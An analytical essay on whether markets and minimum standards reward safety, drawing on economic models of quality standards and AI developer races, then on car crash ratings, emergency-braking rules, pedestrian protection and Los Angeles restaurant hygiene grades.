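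Ronnen's model has two firms that first choose their quality and then compete on price. Higher quality raises development costs but not the cost of producing each unit. Buyers can see the quality, and some value it more than others. Without a standard, the firms choose very different qualities because similar products would force them into a price war. One firm serves the customers who care most about quality, and the other sells a much worse product to the rest.

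A minimum standard forces the worse firm to improve. The two products are now more alike, so customers switch more readily and each firm has to cut its price to keep them. The better firm already met the standard, but it raises its own quality to set its product apart again. Each further improvement costs more than the last, so it restores only part of the original difference in quality. Both products end up better, and prices fall relative to quality. Ronnen found that all consumers gain and more of them buy. The better firm earns less, and the worse firm earns more because the law has committed it to a quality that customers will pay for.

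The better firm's response is small. Napel and Oldehaver use a simple version of the model in which development costs rise with the square of quality. With price competition, the better firm in that version adds about 0.14 units of quality for each unit that a mild standard adds to its rival. Nearly all of the standard's benefit comes from the lower-quality firm.

Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, changed one assumption and reached the opposite conclusion about whether the standard is worth having. The firms still pay for quality in advance, but they then choose how much to produce and the market sets the price, which is known as Cournot competition. Under this assumption, a mild standard always reduces total welfare, meaning the combined gains of buyers and firms.

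In Valletti's model, the better firm still raises its quality, but by even less. Napel and Oldehaver put the rise at no more than about 0.055 units for each unit the worse firm adds. Prices and profits respond differently because firms that have limited their output do not fall into a price war even when their products are similar. They therefore have less reason to keep their qualities far apart. In the same simple version of the model, the worse firm chooses about 36% of the better firm's quality under quantity competition and about 19% under price competition. A standard that narrows this already modest gap adds development costs without making competition much fiercer, so both firms lose profit. Some customers with little interest in quality stop buying, and those who stay with the worse product pay more relative to its quality. Customers who care a lot about quality gain enough to leave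 buyers as a group better off, but not enough to make up for the lost profits.

It isn't obvious which model fits AI. Developers post prices and let customers use as much as they want, which looks like price competition. But they also commit to computing capacity long in advance, and Napel and Oldehaver note that when firms choose capacity first and then set prices, the result can be the same as under quantity competition. Valletti's assumption seems closer to the truth when chips are scarce, and Ronnen's when capacity is plentiful.

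The choice between them matters less than it appears for third-party safety. Valletti counts only the gains and losses of firms and buyers. If higher quality also prevents harm to strangers, that benefit must be added and could outweigh the loss. Ronnen makes the same point in favour of standards, using safety products as the example.

The number of firms matters more. According to Pezzino (2006), in *Minimum quality standards with more than two firms under Cournot competition*, an earlier study by Scarpa found that when three firms compete on price, a minimum standard leads the top firm to lower its quality. The standard forces the worst firm to improve, and the middle firm improves to stay ahead of it. Price competition then intensifies, and the top firm earns too little from its higher quality to justify the expense. Pezzino found that when three firms compete on quantity, the top firm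 raises its quality very slightly and the middle one lowers its own. *The Effects of Minimum Quality Standards* reports that even with only two firms, the top one can lower its quality when products also differ in ways that are matters of taste. Since there are more than two frontier developers, and their models differ in style as well as quality, a legislator should not count on a minimum safety standard to make the leaders safer.

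Ronnen's argument has a more basic limit, because the better firm improves only if customers will pay for the difference between the two products. Customers might pay more for an agent that makes fewer mistakes. But if the law requires every developer to block help with biological weapons, the leader gains no customers by blocking it more thoroughly than the rest. A legal minimum for that kind of safety raises the standard of the developers below it but gives the leader no commercial reason to improve.

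The leading firm can also influence where the government sets the minimum standard. *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards* (Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, 1998) starts from a model of two firms in which a minimum standard leads both to improve quality and raises total welfare. When the higher-quality firm can commit to a quality level before the government sets the standard, the government chooses a weaker standard and welfare falls. A leading AI developer's early voluntary commitment could have this effect even if it is sincere, so legislators should decide what the public needs before asking what the best company already does.

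## How an AI race changes the calculation

A developer deciding whether extra safety is profitable has to consider other companies as well as its customers. A rival may release its model first, or a company that builds a product on the developer's model may do some of the safety work itself. Four recent economic models include these possibilities. Each shows what profit-seeking firms would do under certain assumptions, but none is evidence of what AI companies have done.

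### How a weak floor can reduce safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled a developer, which makes a general-purpose model, and an adapter, which turns that model into a product for one field. Laufer's example of an adapter, in an article for Fast Company Middle East, was a company that builds an application for writing clinical notes.

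The government first sets a minimum level of safety for the developer, the adapter or both. The two firms then agree how to share the revenue. The developer decides how safe to make its model, and then the adapter decides how much safety to add before it sells the product. A safer product brings in more revenue, so both firms have some reason to invest in safety. Both earn nothing if one of them withdraws.

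Suppose the product brings in $100 million for each unit of safety, and the two firms split this equally. Safety gets harder to add as a firm does more of it, and adding it costs the firm $100 million times the square of the amount added. Each firm adds 0.25 units, for a total of 0.50, because any further work would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. Each receives $25 million, spends $6.25 million and keeps $18.75 million.

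Now suppose the law forbids the adapter to sell a product with safety below 0.40. The product already exceeds that level, but the developer can now stop its safety work altogether because the adapter has to make up the difference. The adapter spends $16 million to reach 0.40 alone and still keeps $4 million, so it stays in business. The developer loses $5 million in revenue but saves $6.25 million in costs. The product's safety falls from 0.50 to the legal minimum.

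Without the law, doing this would cut the developer's profit to $12.5 million, because the adapter would add only its usual 0.25.

| Legal minimum | Developer adds | Adapter adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | $18.75 million | $18.75 million |
| 0.40 for the adapter | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | $20 million | $4 million |
| 1.00 for the adapter | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | $41.4 million | $0 |
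| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 for the adapter | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | $25 million | $25 million |

In this example, a floor on the adapter reduces safety if it lies between 0.375 and 0.50. Below 0.375, the developer loses more revenue than it saves by leaving the safety work to the adapter. Above 0.50, the adapter cannot afford to do all the work, so the developer has to do some of it. A strict floor on the adapter alone therefore raises safety, but the developer ends up with all the profit.

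The range of harmful floors widens as the developer's share of the revenue grows. It runs from 0.45 to 0.50 if the developer gets 20%, and from about 0.30 to 0.50 if it gets 80%. Laufer and colleagues proved that, with costs of this kind, whenever both firms get some of the revenue, there is a weak floor on the adapter that reduces safety.

In this example, setting a modest legal minimum for the developer as well would prevent the problem. If the law required 0.12 from the developer and 0.40 from the adapter, the developer would save too little by cutting back and would return to 0.25.

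Stricter floors on both firms can raise safety and profits together, as in the last row of the table. An informal agreement could not achieve this because the adapter would profit from breaking it. Once the developer had added 0.50, the adapter would earn $31.25 million by adding only 0.25, compared with $25 million if it kept its word. The developer would then earn $12.5 million, so it would not add 0.50 in the first place. A law that binds both firms lets each trust the other's promise, and Laufer and colleagues suggested that this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

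A weak legal minimum can reduce safety only if the market already rewards some safety work, because firms that would do none without a law have nothing to cut. In this model, weak minimums are therefore a greater threat to the safety work that customers already pay for than to safeguards against weapons misuse, which may earn firms nothing.

The state laws on frontier AI apply to the original developer, and Laufer and colleagues found that a legal minimum did not backfire when it applied only to the developer. Their warning is more relevant to weak rules for the hospitals and software companies that use the models. They also assume that the law sets a level of safety and punishes firms that fall short, whereas most duties in the state laws concern plans.

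### Customers who compete with each other

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a developer that sells to several competing businesses. For example, the customers might be travel agencies that use its chatbot to answer travellers' questions. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers.

The developer invests in safety first, then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies pay for further safety training if they want it, then decide how much to sell. Only the agencies lose reputation or face regulatory penalties when accidents happen. More training data makes accidents rarer, but each addition helps less than the last. In a typical case of Tsoy's formula, an agency needs four times as much data to halve the cost of avoidable accidents.

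Competition makes this safety work more attractive to each agency. Take two agencies that sell similar services (0.8 on Tsoy's scale, where 1 means identical) and earn $100 million each. Their cost per sale, including accidents, is half the most that any customer would pay. If one cuts this cost by a fifth through safety work, its profit rises by about $78 million before it pays for the work. Its rival loses about $25 million because some customers switch. The first agency would therefore spend up to about $78 million on safety work that brings the two agencies a combined gain of only about $53 million.

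Tsoy found that competition generally leads the developer's customers to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The developer may invest less than would maximise either those profits or market welfare, which also includes consumers' gains, because it pays for safety work before negotiating fees and its customers keep part of the benefit. Suppose $10 million of safety work would save customers $15 million, and the developer could collect half of that in higher fees. It would earn back only $7.5 million, so it would not do the work.

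The model covers failures such as toxic language and unqualified advice, but not catastrophic risks. An accident that hurts a stranger matters to the agency only if it leads to a penalty or bad publicity. Within those limits, the result is encouraging for safety that affects buyers, because business customers have a commercial reason to demand it and to pay for some of it themselves.

In both Tsoy's model and that of Laufer and colleagues, firms are rewarded for how safe their product actually is, so they don't need a reputation premium, although a real developer might.

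### Why the two models disagree about weak floors

In Tsoy's model, minimum standards for the developer or its customers increase safety investment, and weak ones do not backfire. Strict standards reduce profits, which might slow AI adoption or drive the developer out of the market.

Tsoy attributed the disagreement to the simple costs that Laufer and colleagues assumed, and to their not modelling competition between adapters or the bargaining process directly. Laufer and colleagues left competition between adapters to future work. But they simulated 49,686 games with different floors and revenue splits, and weak floors still reduced safety under all three bargaining rules. The ability to bargain is therefore not enough to explain the disagreement.

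What the firms bargain over, and when, seems to matter more. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the firms share revenue, so the developer pays none of the adapter's extra costs. In Tsoy's model, the firms negotiate the developer's fee after it has invested, and the fee depends on how much the customer stands to gain. A developer that neglects safety raises its customers' costs and so collects less from them.

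Suppose the firms in the numerical example instead wait until the developer has invested, then split equally whatever revenue remains after the adapter's safety costs. With no law, the developer still adds 0.25, but the adapter now adds 0.50 because the developer in effect pays half the adapter's costs, so final safety is 0.75. If the developer stopped its safety work, its profit would fall from $18.75 million to $12.5 million. A floor on the adapter could not make stopping more attractive, because it could only force the adapter to do more safety work than suited the two firms, leaving them less to split.

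A small software company that pays a listed price for an AI model probably resembles the adapter in Laufer and colleagues' model, because it cannot pass extra costs back to the developer. A large customer that renegotiates its contract is closer to the adapter in Tsoy's model. A legislator who doesn't know which kind of contract is more common could set a modest floor for the developer alongside any floor for adapters. That would prevent the backfiring in the numerical example, and Tsoy also found that floors on developers increase safety investment.

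### The advantage of releasing first

The models discussed so far have a single developer, apart from a brief extension by Tsoy, so we can learn little from them about a race between developers. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two developers, each with a new product that may be unsafe. In the first of two periods, each developer either releases its product or holds it back for beta testing (trials before a full release). A release reveals whether the product is safe, and the developer can withdraw an unsafe one before the second period. Beta testing usually gives a less certain answer.

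In this model, a safe product makes a profit, while an unsafe one can cause a catastrophe, and its developer pays for only part of the harm. Customers don't pay extra for caution, so its reward is lower liability. But caution can delay release, and the first developer to release wins a larger share of the market. Choi and colleagues gave several reasons to expect this first-mover advantage in AI: user data improves an AI model, a better model helps its developer build the next one, and customers find it hard to switch once an AI agent has learned their habits.

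Suppose testing is perfect, and the two products are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 60% chance of being safe. A developer that releases early loses $1 million on average in the first period, because it may be liable. If the products turn out to be safe, the second-period market is worth $10 million. The developers split this equally if they released at the same time, but if one released first, that developer gets $8 million and the other gets $2 million.

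If both developers wait, each expects to earn $3 million (60% of $5 million). If only one releases early, it expects $3.8 million and the other expects $1.2 million. If both release early, each expects $2 million. Early release pays better whatever the rival does, so both release early and earn less than if both had waited. The public also faces a risk of catastrophe that testing would have removed.

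This result depends on the size of the first-mover advantage. If the first developer to release got $6 million of the later market and the other got $4 million, releasing first would bring in only $2.6 million, so both would wait.

Choi and colleagues found that a race to the bottom is more likely when the two products have similar risks. Being first is most valuable when the rival's product is also safe, because that rival would otherwise take half the market. Since frontier developers use similar methods, one developer's success may make its rivals more confident that their own models are safe, and so more eager to release them.

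Similar risks can also make developers wait. If testing is unreliable, a developer can learn more by watching what happens when its rival releases a similar product, so each may hold back, hoping the other goes first. Choi and colleagues called this "insufficient entry", because the two firms' combined profits would be higher if both released and learned from the results. But they found that when a catastrophe would do great harm to society, it is best for the public if neither releases in the first period, unless later gains count for sufficiently more than present ones.

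In the model, developers race to the bottom when the chance that their products are unsafe is low. As that chance rises, each developer waits for the other, and then nobody releases early. A developer that thought its product very dangerous would hold it back even without a law. The race occurs when developers consider the risk low enough to take, which is worrying if they are wrong.

The model also assumes that withdrawing an unsafe product ends the harm. That is plausible for a chatbot that runs on its developer's own computers, but much less so for an AI model that anyone can download and keep. Releasing such a model to test its safety would therefore be more dangerous.

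Liability can correct some of this, but full liability isn't always best. Suppose a catastrophe would do $100 billion of harm and the developer would have to pay $20 billion. Other people would bear the remaining $80 billion, four times the developer's share. Choi and colleagues found that the incentives of a developer with no rivals would then match society's only if consumers also gain four times as much from a safe product as the developer earns. A developer that had to pay for all the harm but received only part of the benefit would be too cautious. With a rival, even well-designed liability may fail to stop early release, so they saw a case for direct rules based on risk, such as the EU's AI Act.

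### What more racers do to safety

Rivals may also decide how much to spend on safety years before they have anything to release. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which reduces the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. A catastrophe would harm every firm, including those that had left the race.

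Researchers found that when more firms share the same total resources, the firms put more of those resources into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

A company may compete for a prize with a negative expected value because leaving the race would not protect it from a catastrophe caused by another firm. Suppose ten equal firms are racing for a prize worth $100 billion, with a 20% chance that the winner causes a catastrophe that costs each firm $600 billion. The expected value of winning is minus $40 billion (80% of $100 billion, less 20% of $600 billion). A firm that drops out still faces an expected loss of $120 billion from the catastrophe. If it stays, it also has a one-in-ten chance of winning the prize, which reduces its expected loss to $112 billion.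 It therefore does better to stay, as long as its departure would not make the race safer.

Restricting resources such as computing power does not always reduce the risk. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, more resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each can then do more safety work alongside its other research. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that this effect reverses once the number of firms passes the critical level.

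| Model | What safety earns | Does competition raise or lower safety? | Kind of harm | Assumption that drives the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laufer and colleagues | More revenue for the developer and adapter | Not tested, because the two firms are partners | Harm that affects what buyers will pay | The developer shares the adapter's revenue but not its costs |
| Tsoy | Fewer costly accidents for business customers, and higher fees for the developer | Raises it among business customers | Everyday errors, not catastrophes | The developer invests before it negotiates its fees |
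| Choi and colleagues | Lower liability | Lowers it when being first is valuable enough, but can also delay release | Catastrophic harm, partly paid for by the developer | The first to release keeps a larger share of the market |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | A lower chance of a catastrophe that hurts every firm | Lowers it | Catastrophe from AGI | Being first is very valuable, and resources spent on speed cannot go to safety |

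Competition raises safety in Tsoy's model because customers suffer from accidents and lose business to safer rivals. In the two models of rival developers, the reward goes to whoever arrives first, and much of the harm falls on others. A real developer faces both kinds of competition, so it could improve the reliability its customers demand while cutting tests for catastrophic misuse because they would delay its next release.

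### When one firm's promise slows the others

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give the race to the top some theoretical support. In their model, if one firm credibly commits to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its competitors slow down too. The race becomes safer, and all the firms may be better off.

The model by Choi and colleagues shows when such a promise would fail. In the example where the first mover takes $8 million of the $10 million market, a developer that promises to wait lets its rival go first. The rival then expects to earn $3.8 million and the cautious developer $1.2 million, so a board that cared only about profit would not make the promise.

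But Choi and colleagues also describe races driven by fear of missing out, in which each developer releases early only because it expects the other to. One credible promise to wait could stop such a race. Before making a costly promise, a board should ask whether its rivals would still rush if they were certain it would wait.

Rivals also need a reason to believe a developer's safety promise. Even a pledge that California can enforce may not be enough, because the law lets the developer weaken it later. A rival planning its next two years of research would be unwise to rely on it.

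A law that binds every developer doesn't depend on this trust. Bueno de Mesquita told the University of Chicago that firms may support industry-wide rules because shared limits reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. A company that calls for regulation while racing as fast as it can may therefore be sincere. But the call alone does little to slow its rivals, who can keep racing until the law passes.

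## Car crash ratings on top of legal minimums

The car industry offers evidence of what firms do in practice, because few industries come as close to having a market for safety above a legal minimum. Every new car must meet legal safety standards. Independent testers then put cars through harder tests and publish a grade for each model, so buyers can see which cars exceed the minimum.

### Selling safety before there were ratings

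In 1956, when American law set few safety standards for cars and nobody rated their safety, Ford tried to use safety to sell its cars. Its new models had stronger door latches and a steering wheel designed to collapse slowly in a crash. Buyers could order seat belts and a padded dashboard as extras. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history written for the American road safety regulator, reports that Ford set aside a third of its $21.8 million advertising budget to promote safety.

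General Motors had argued that the public might not use seat belts and said it would not offer them. By late autumn 1955, within about three months of Ford's launch, it was offering them too, so for one season Ford had started something like a competition to improve safety.

Then Ford dropped the campaign. Many in the industry concluded that "safety doesn't sell", according to *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, The Henry Ford museum's note on one of the advertisements. Ronan disagreed. One in seven buyers ordered belts, far more than Ford had expected, and 31% of people at the Chicago motor show who wanted a Ford gave safety as their main reason. But people could name safety in a survey without spending anything, and most buyers did not pay the roughly $30 that a pair of front belts cost.

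Mac's Motor City Garage's *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety* says that Ford neither gained ground on Chevrolet nor lost ground to it in 1956. Chevrolet had restyled its cars that year and Ford had barely changed its own, so the sales figures don't show whether Ford's safety campaign prevented a loss or made no difference.

Buyers who wanted seat belts could not tell good ones from bad. Ronan reports that Consumers Union tested 39 brands early in 1956, and two-thirds failed to meet minimum performance standards. The failures included belts sold as options on Chevrolets and Packards. The carmakers' trade association had opposed work on a common standard, calling it premature.

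Volvo introduced the three-point belt in 1959 and let other carmakers use the design for free, but drivers still had to wear it. Nash, an American carmaker, had fitted lap belts to 40,000 cars in 1949 and found a year later that only 1,000 had been used. American law required front belts in new cars from 1968, yet in the early 1980s fewer than one driver in five wore one. In 1984 New York passed the first state law requiring drivers to wear belts. Other states followed, and about nine in ten front-seat occupants now wear them.

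Many people undervalued seat belts, even though belts protect the person who wears them and so should have been easy for the market to reward. Part of the reason was a belief that it was safer to be thrown out of a crashing car.

### Tests harder than the law's

In 1979 the US government began publishing crash-test results for new cars, which it later turned into star ratings. It ran frontal crashes at 35 miles per hour, compared with 30 in the legal tests. Crash energy rises with the square of speed, so each car had to absorb about 36% more energy. Euro NCAP, a European programme backed by governments and motoring clubs, published its first ratings in 1997 and also used a faster frontal test than the legal one. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, added types of crash that the federally required tests did not cover.

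A car that does badly in these tests is still legal to sell, so a bad rating hurts the maker only if buyers, insurers or the press react to it.

In all three programmes, the tester chooses the tests and gives buyers a simple grade, whereas AI developers choose the tests for their own system cards.

### Scores, sales and deaths

Crash-test scores rose a great deal. When IIHS introduced a side-impact test in 2003, only about one in five models earned a "good" rating. Almost all current models do, according to IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test*. In Europe, carmakers complained in 1997 that no car could earn four stars from Euro NCAP, but a Volvo did so that July.

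Once nearly every car has the top grade, the grade no longer helps anyone sell a car. IIHS therefore made its side test harder. Twenty small SUVs that had all been rated good in the old test got widely varying results in the new one. A tester can give companies a reason to compete again by raising the standard each time most of them meet it.

It is harder to show that buyers responded. A carmaker that redesigns a model for a better score usually also changes its looks, engine and price, so a rise in sales could have several causes. The best-known European example is the Rover 100, which received one star in 1997 and went out of production within about a year, but it was an old design that Rover would have had to replace soon anyway.

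Carmakers' lobbying suggests that they think customers pay attention to crash ratings. In 2025 the industry persuaded the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American regulator, to postpone tougher rating criteria for a year, after complaining that very few vehicles would qualify for the top ratings in time. The Spokesman-Review's *NHTSA delays new car rating updates for one year at industry request* reports that carmakers covet five-star ratings and that many buyers take them into account. This evidence doesn't show how much extra buyers pay for higher-rated cars, so it can't show whether the reward covers the cost of the added safety.

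The evidence on deaths is stronger. IIHS cites a 2011 study of ten years of crash data, which found that drivers of cars with good side ratings were 70% less likely to die in a driver's-side crash than drivers of cars rated poor.

The study compares people who had already crashed, so the difference cannot arise simply because careful people buy safe cars and crash less often. The difference could partly reflect other improvements, since cars with good ratings are often newer designs. IIHS also has an interest in showing that its ratings predict deaths. Even so, a difference as large as 70% suggests that the test measured something that matters in real crashes.

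### The small-overlap test

By 2012 nearly every new car did well in the existing frontal tests, yet more than 10,000 Americans a year still died in frontal crashes, the IIHS president said in InvestorPlace's *Luxury Cars Don't Score So Hot on New Frontal Crash Test*. One reason was that cars often hit a tree, pole or other vehicle with only a front corner. The impact then largely misses the main crumple zones, which absorb energy by collapsing, and pushes the front wheel and suspension back towards the driver. According to Insurance Journal (2012), these crashes made up nearly a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured someone in the front seats.

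The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) designed a test to imitate crashes in which only a front corner of the car hits an object. In the test, a car travelling at 40 miles per hour hits a rigid, five-foot-tall barrier with the outer 25% of its front on the driver's side. A belted dummy sits in the driver's seat. Gardner Web's *Luxury Cars Fare Poorly in New IIHS Crash Test* notes that federal standards did not require such a test.

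Claims Journal (2012) lists the results for the first 11 cars tested, all midsize luxury or near-luxury models. The Acura TL and Volvo S60 were rated good, and the Infiniti G was rated acceptable. Four cars were rated marginal and four poor, including a Mercedes-Benz C-Class and an Audi A4. Most of these expensive cars gave weak protection in a type of crash that nobody had been rating.

Manufacturers then redesigned their cars, and more cars earned good ratings. In 2016 IIHS checked whether the improvement extended to the front passenger by running the same kind of crash on the passenger side of seven small SUVs, all rated good on the driver's side. In *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, Mueller and Nolan (2016) describe the tests and provisionally rate each vehicle on how well the cabin held its shape, the forces on the dummies, and how well the belts and airbags controlled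 the dummies' movement. Only the Hyundai Tucson performed well enough for a good rating, and the other six ranged from poor to acceptable, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016).

IIHS began rating the passenger side in 2017. For 2018, it required a good or acceptable passenger-side rating for its highest award, Top Safety Pick+. FenderBender's *IIHS Rates Five Small SUVs Good* (2018) reports that five of the seven small SUVs in a new round of ratings in April 2018 earned good passenger-side ratings.

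| Year | Vehicles | Side tested | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 11 midsize luxury and near-luxury cars | Driver's | 2 good, 1 acceptable, 4 marginal, 4 poor |
| 2016 | 7 small SUVs already rated good on the driver's side | Passenger's | 1 good, 6 from poor to acceptable |
| 2018 | 7 small SUVs | Passenger's | 5 good |

The 2016 results don't prove that six manufacturers knowingly left the passenger side weak. The Auto Channel's *IIHS Crash Ratings Mid-size Cars* (2017) explains that cars are not symmetrical, so a design that works on the left may fail on the right. But a manufacturer that had tested both sides equally would probably have found the problem. Designing to the test in this way is legal and involves no lying, unlike Volkswagen's use of software to cheat emissions tests.

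The neglected person was the front passenger, often the buyer's husband, wife or child. Buyers surely cared about these passengers, but the passenger side had no grade, and buyers probably assumed that a good rating covered the whole front seat. An AI developer could leave a similar gap if buyers judged it on one well-known test. It might train its model to refuse the kinds of question in that test but do little about the same danger in other forms.

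### Other explanations for the gains

Carmakers had reasons besides ratings to make cars safer. Regulators raised legal standards, injured people sued, and airbags and electronic controls became better and cheaper. If these explain the safety gains, the history of car safety is a poor argument for leaving AI safety to the market.

The small-overlap results help separate these causes. No federal standard required the test on either side of the car. A manufacturer that had learned to protect the driver had most of the technology it needed to protect the passenger, and an injured passenger could also sue. Yet in 2016, when only the driver side was rated, protection was good on that side and mostly worse on the passenger side. Two years later, when the passenger side counted towards an award, most of the small SUVs in the new round did well on that side too.

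Carmakers may have protected the driver first because every car has a driver and many have no passenger. The 2016 and 2018 rounds were also small and did not cover the same set of models. Ratings are still the best explanation for the order in which the improvements came. They explain much less of the long fall in road deaths, which also owes much to seat belt laws, drink-driving laws and better roads.

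Legal standards and liability may also help explain why ratings work. Because the law keeps every car above a minimum, testers can concentrate on harder crashes, and careful manufacturers do not have to compete with cars that lack basic protection. The evidence therefore supports using ratings on top of a legal minimum. Ford's 1956 safety campaign, which lasted less than two years, is closer to a test of what happens without ratings.

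### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras or radar to detect an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver does not. In 2016, 20 carmakers promised to fit it to nearly all their new American vehicles by 2022, though no regulator could enforce the promise. By the end of 2023, all 20 had fitted it to at least 95% of those vehicles, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report.

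Critics of the pledge objected that nothing guaranteed the brakes would work well. A car can have the system and still fail to stop in time. In 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to set minimum performance standards, and the agency issued them in 2024. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* sets out the main requirements:

- The car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 miles per hour.
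- It must detect pedestrians in daylight and in darkness.
- It must brake automatically at up to 90 miles per hour when a collision with a vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 when it detects a pedestrian.

NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. It estimated the cost at $354 million a year, or less than $25 per new vehicle if Americans buy 15 million. The industry objected mainly on technical grounds. Its trade group sued in January 2025, calling the rule "practically impossible" to meet with available technology and warning that cars would brake unpredictably. The court paused the case the next month while the new administration reviewed the rule.

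On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031, and the proposal is open for comment. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* says that in early tests, 2025 models had difficulty consistently avoiding collisions at high speed and in low light. The agency also feared that manufacturers would be unable to certify some vehicles, which would make those vehicles illegal to sell, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a statement from the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety that called the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

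Carmakers have exaggerated before about what they cannot build, as they did with Euro NCAP's four-star rating, but in this case the regulator's own tests partly support them.

People often hope AI will follow this path, in which leading firms adopt a practice, others copy it and the law then makes it compulsory. With braking, the first two steps took about seven years. The last is still unfinished ten years after the pledge, and American carmakers can lawfully sell a new car without the system until the deadline arrives. Companies agreed fairly easily to fit the equipment, but they have fought a rule about how well it must work. Legislators who turn AI developers' voluntary commitments into law could meet the same resistance when they move from requiring a test to requiring a particular result.

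### People who did not choose the car

A better bonnet or bumper might save a pedestrian's life, but it doesn't protect the driver who pays for it, and the pedestrian has no say in which car the driver buys. If the market rewards only safety that protects the buyer, we would expect protection for pedestrians to have lagged behind protection for occupants.

The US government began publishing occupant crash results in 1979 but did not publish pedestrian crash results until 18 September 2026. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* describes tests that measure the risk of injury when a child's or adult's head hits the bonnet or windscreen, and when a leg hits the front of the car. In the first round, 102 models from 10 manufacturers passed. The announcement did not say how many failed, and manufacturers do not have to submit results for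 every model. A car's page on the ratings website shows its pedestrian result separately from its occupant crash ratings.

The government's ratings now also cover automatic braking for pedestrians. CollisionWeek's *Tesla Model Y First to Pass NHTSA's New ADAS Pass/Fail Tests* (2026) reports that a version of the Model Y became the first vehicle to pass the updated driver-assistance tests, which include pedestrian braking, in May 2026.

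Euro NCAP has tested pedestrian protection since 1997. At first it rated pedestrian protection separately, and for years manufacturers advertised four or five stars for occupant protection while many of the same cars scored poorly for pedestrians. Publishing the pedestrian ratings was evidently not enough when few buyers cared about them. In 2009 Euro NCAP made pedestrian protection part of the overall star rating, so a car that did badly on it could no longer get five stars. Buyers who look only at the overall rating now reward pedestrian safety without meaning to. European law has also required some pedestrian protection since the 2000s, so later improvements were not due to the ratings alone.

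About 4,100 pedestrians died on American roads in 2009 and more than 7,300 in 2023. Deaths among people inside cars and light trucks changed far less, and pedestrian deaths in the European Union fell over roughly the same period. These figures show that cars can become much safer for the people inside them while the danger to people outside grows. They don't measure the effect of ratings, because road design, speed, phone use and vehicle size all affect them.

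Some safety features protect both a car's occupants and other people. IIHS required good headlights for its highest award in 2018, and a driver who can see further at night is less likely to hit anyone. But buyers' concern for their own safety can make other people less safe. A heavier vehicle usually protects its occupants better in a collision with a lighter one, and does more damage to whatever it hits. A market that rewarded only occupant safety would encourage people to buy heavier vehicles.

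## What public grades changed in restaurants, hospitals and nursing homes

Because outsiders run the crash tests, a carmaker has to change the car to change its grade. Other grades can improve without anyone becoming safer. An inspector may round up a score, a surgeon may turn away patients who are likely to die, and a nursing home may leave accidents out of its own reports. To find out whether safety has improved, researchers look for an outcome that isn't part of the score, such as the number of hospital admissions.

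### Los Angeles restaurant grades

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county ordered restaurants to display a hygiene grade in the window, starting in January 1998. County inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but now customers would see the result. A score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. The county closed restaurants that scored below 60 twice in a row, so the grades distinguished between restaurants that were already well above the legal minimum.

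Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined the county's inspection records for 1996 to 1998 with restaurants' quarterly revenue, from confidential tax data, and with hospital admissions across California. Cities within the county made grade display compulsory at different times, and until then each restaurant could choose whether to show its card, so the economists could compare compulsory with voluntary display.

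The average score rose from about 75 to about 90 over the three years, but most of the rise came from changes in scoring rather than from the cards. In July 1997 the county stopped scoring the inspector's overall impression, which added about 8 points. Another scoring change in March 1998 added about 2. Jin and Leslie attributed 4.4 points to compulsory cards and 3.3 to voluntary ones. Attributing the whole rise to the cards would therefore overstate their effect more than threefold.

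Customers responded to the grades. Before the cards, a change in a restaurant's hygiene score made no difference to its revenue. Under compulsory display, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. The average restaurant took in about $260,000 a year, so an A brought in roughly $13,000 a year more revenue than a B. The study had no figures for what better hygiene cost, so it can't show the effect on profit.

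Inspectors seem to have responded to the grade cards too. Before the cards, scores were spread smoothly, but afterwards many restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest score that earned an A. Jin and Leslie thought it more likely that inspectors were ignoring occasional violations to spare restaurants that would otherwise have just missed an A than that restaurants were aiming for 90 because a higher score earned nothing extra.

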